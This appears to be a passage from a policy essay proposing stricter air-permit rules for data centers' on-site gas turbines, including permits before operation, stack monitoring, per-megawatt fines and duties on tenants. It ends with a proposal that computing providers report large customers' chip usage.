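The four changes in the table would make permits more effective, mainly for the purpose they already serve. None would address algorithmic progress, and none would work if Congress exempted data centers from the law.

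| Change | Problems it would address | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No operation before a permit | On-site generation on trailers; sites that are running before anyone reviews them | Agencies under pressure to approve |
| Continuous emission monitoring | Regulators' reliance on the operator's own figures | No view of what the computing is for |
| Penalties tied to capacity | Fines that are trivial for a large site, in any state if the rule is federal | Officials who do not want to enforce |
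| Duties on tenants | Capacity sold between developers | Developers that own their sites; customers that split their orders |

The Clean Air Act already forbids building a major source without a permit, so a rule against early operation would address the dispute over whether portable equipment needs one. A state could require in its implementation plan that every generator supplying a data center have a permit before it runs, even if it sits on a trailer, and that the agency count all of a site's generators together. Once EPA approved the plan, federal courts could enforce it. To make the rule harder to ignore, a city could refuse to let anyone occupy the building until it had seen the air permit, and the state could forbid the gas utility to turn on the supply without a permit.

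Honest companies would have to wait as well, and some would lose a lot of money. States could shorten the wait by issuing a standard permit for temporary plants, as Mississippi's rules already allow its Permit Board to do. A company that accepted fixed terms, such as selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every turbine and a cap on total emissions, could start within weeks instead of a year, so it would have less reason to look for an exemption.

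Continuous monitoring means an instrument in each exhaust stack that records nitrogen oxides hour by hour. Large power plants that sell electricity to the grid generally have these monitors. If the Southaven turbines had them, nobody would have needed a satellite to estimate their emissions. Sanders's bill instead calls for reports from monitors at the fence line, which measure something closer to what neighbors breathe. But fence-line monitors can't easily show where the pollution came from, so a regulator needs both. Stack monitors would also show roughly how hard a site was running, which an AI regulator could compare with reported computing power.

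A fine set per megawatt would grow with the size of the site. Cleanview's estimate of data center revenue works out to $27,000 to $33,000 per megawatt per day, and a maximum fine on that scale would remove most of the incentive to start early. Congress would have to change the federal maximum, but states could raise their own. Counting only the megawatts that ran would be fairer. Otherwise, VoltaGrid could have owed more than $2 million a day for its 90-megawatt plant in Covington, which was still under construction and had produced no power when Georgia stopped it.

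Lawmakers could require a tenant to obtain the air permits for a data center's power supply before taking a large amount of capacity there, and make the tenant share the penalty if it knowingly used electricity from unpermitted generators. This would have forced Anthropic to ask about Southaven before it booked capacity at Colossus 2. Lawmakers would have to decide whether generators count as unpermitted when a state agency has called them exempt.

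The duty that matters for AI is a computing provider's duty to report on its customers. Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms describes proposals under which a company that rents out computing power must identify its large customers, count the chip-hours they use, and warn when one approaches a regulatory threshold. Providers already collect most of this information for billing. A customer could still split its work among several providers, so someone would have to add up its total use. A developer that trains only on its own machines has no provider to report it, so it would have to report its own use, under an AI law and not an air permit.
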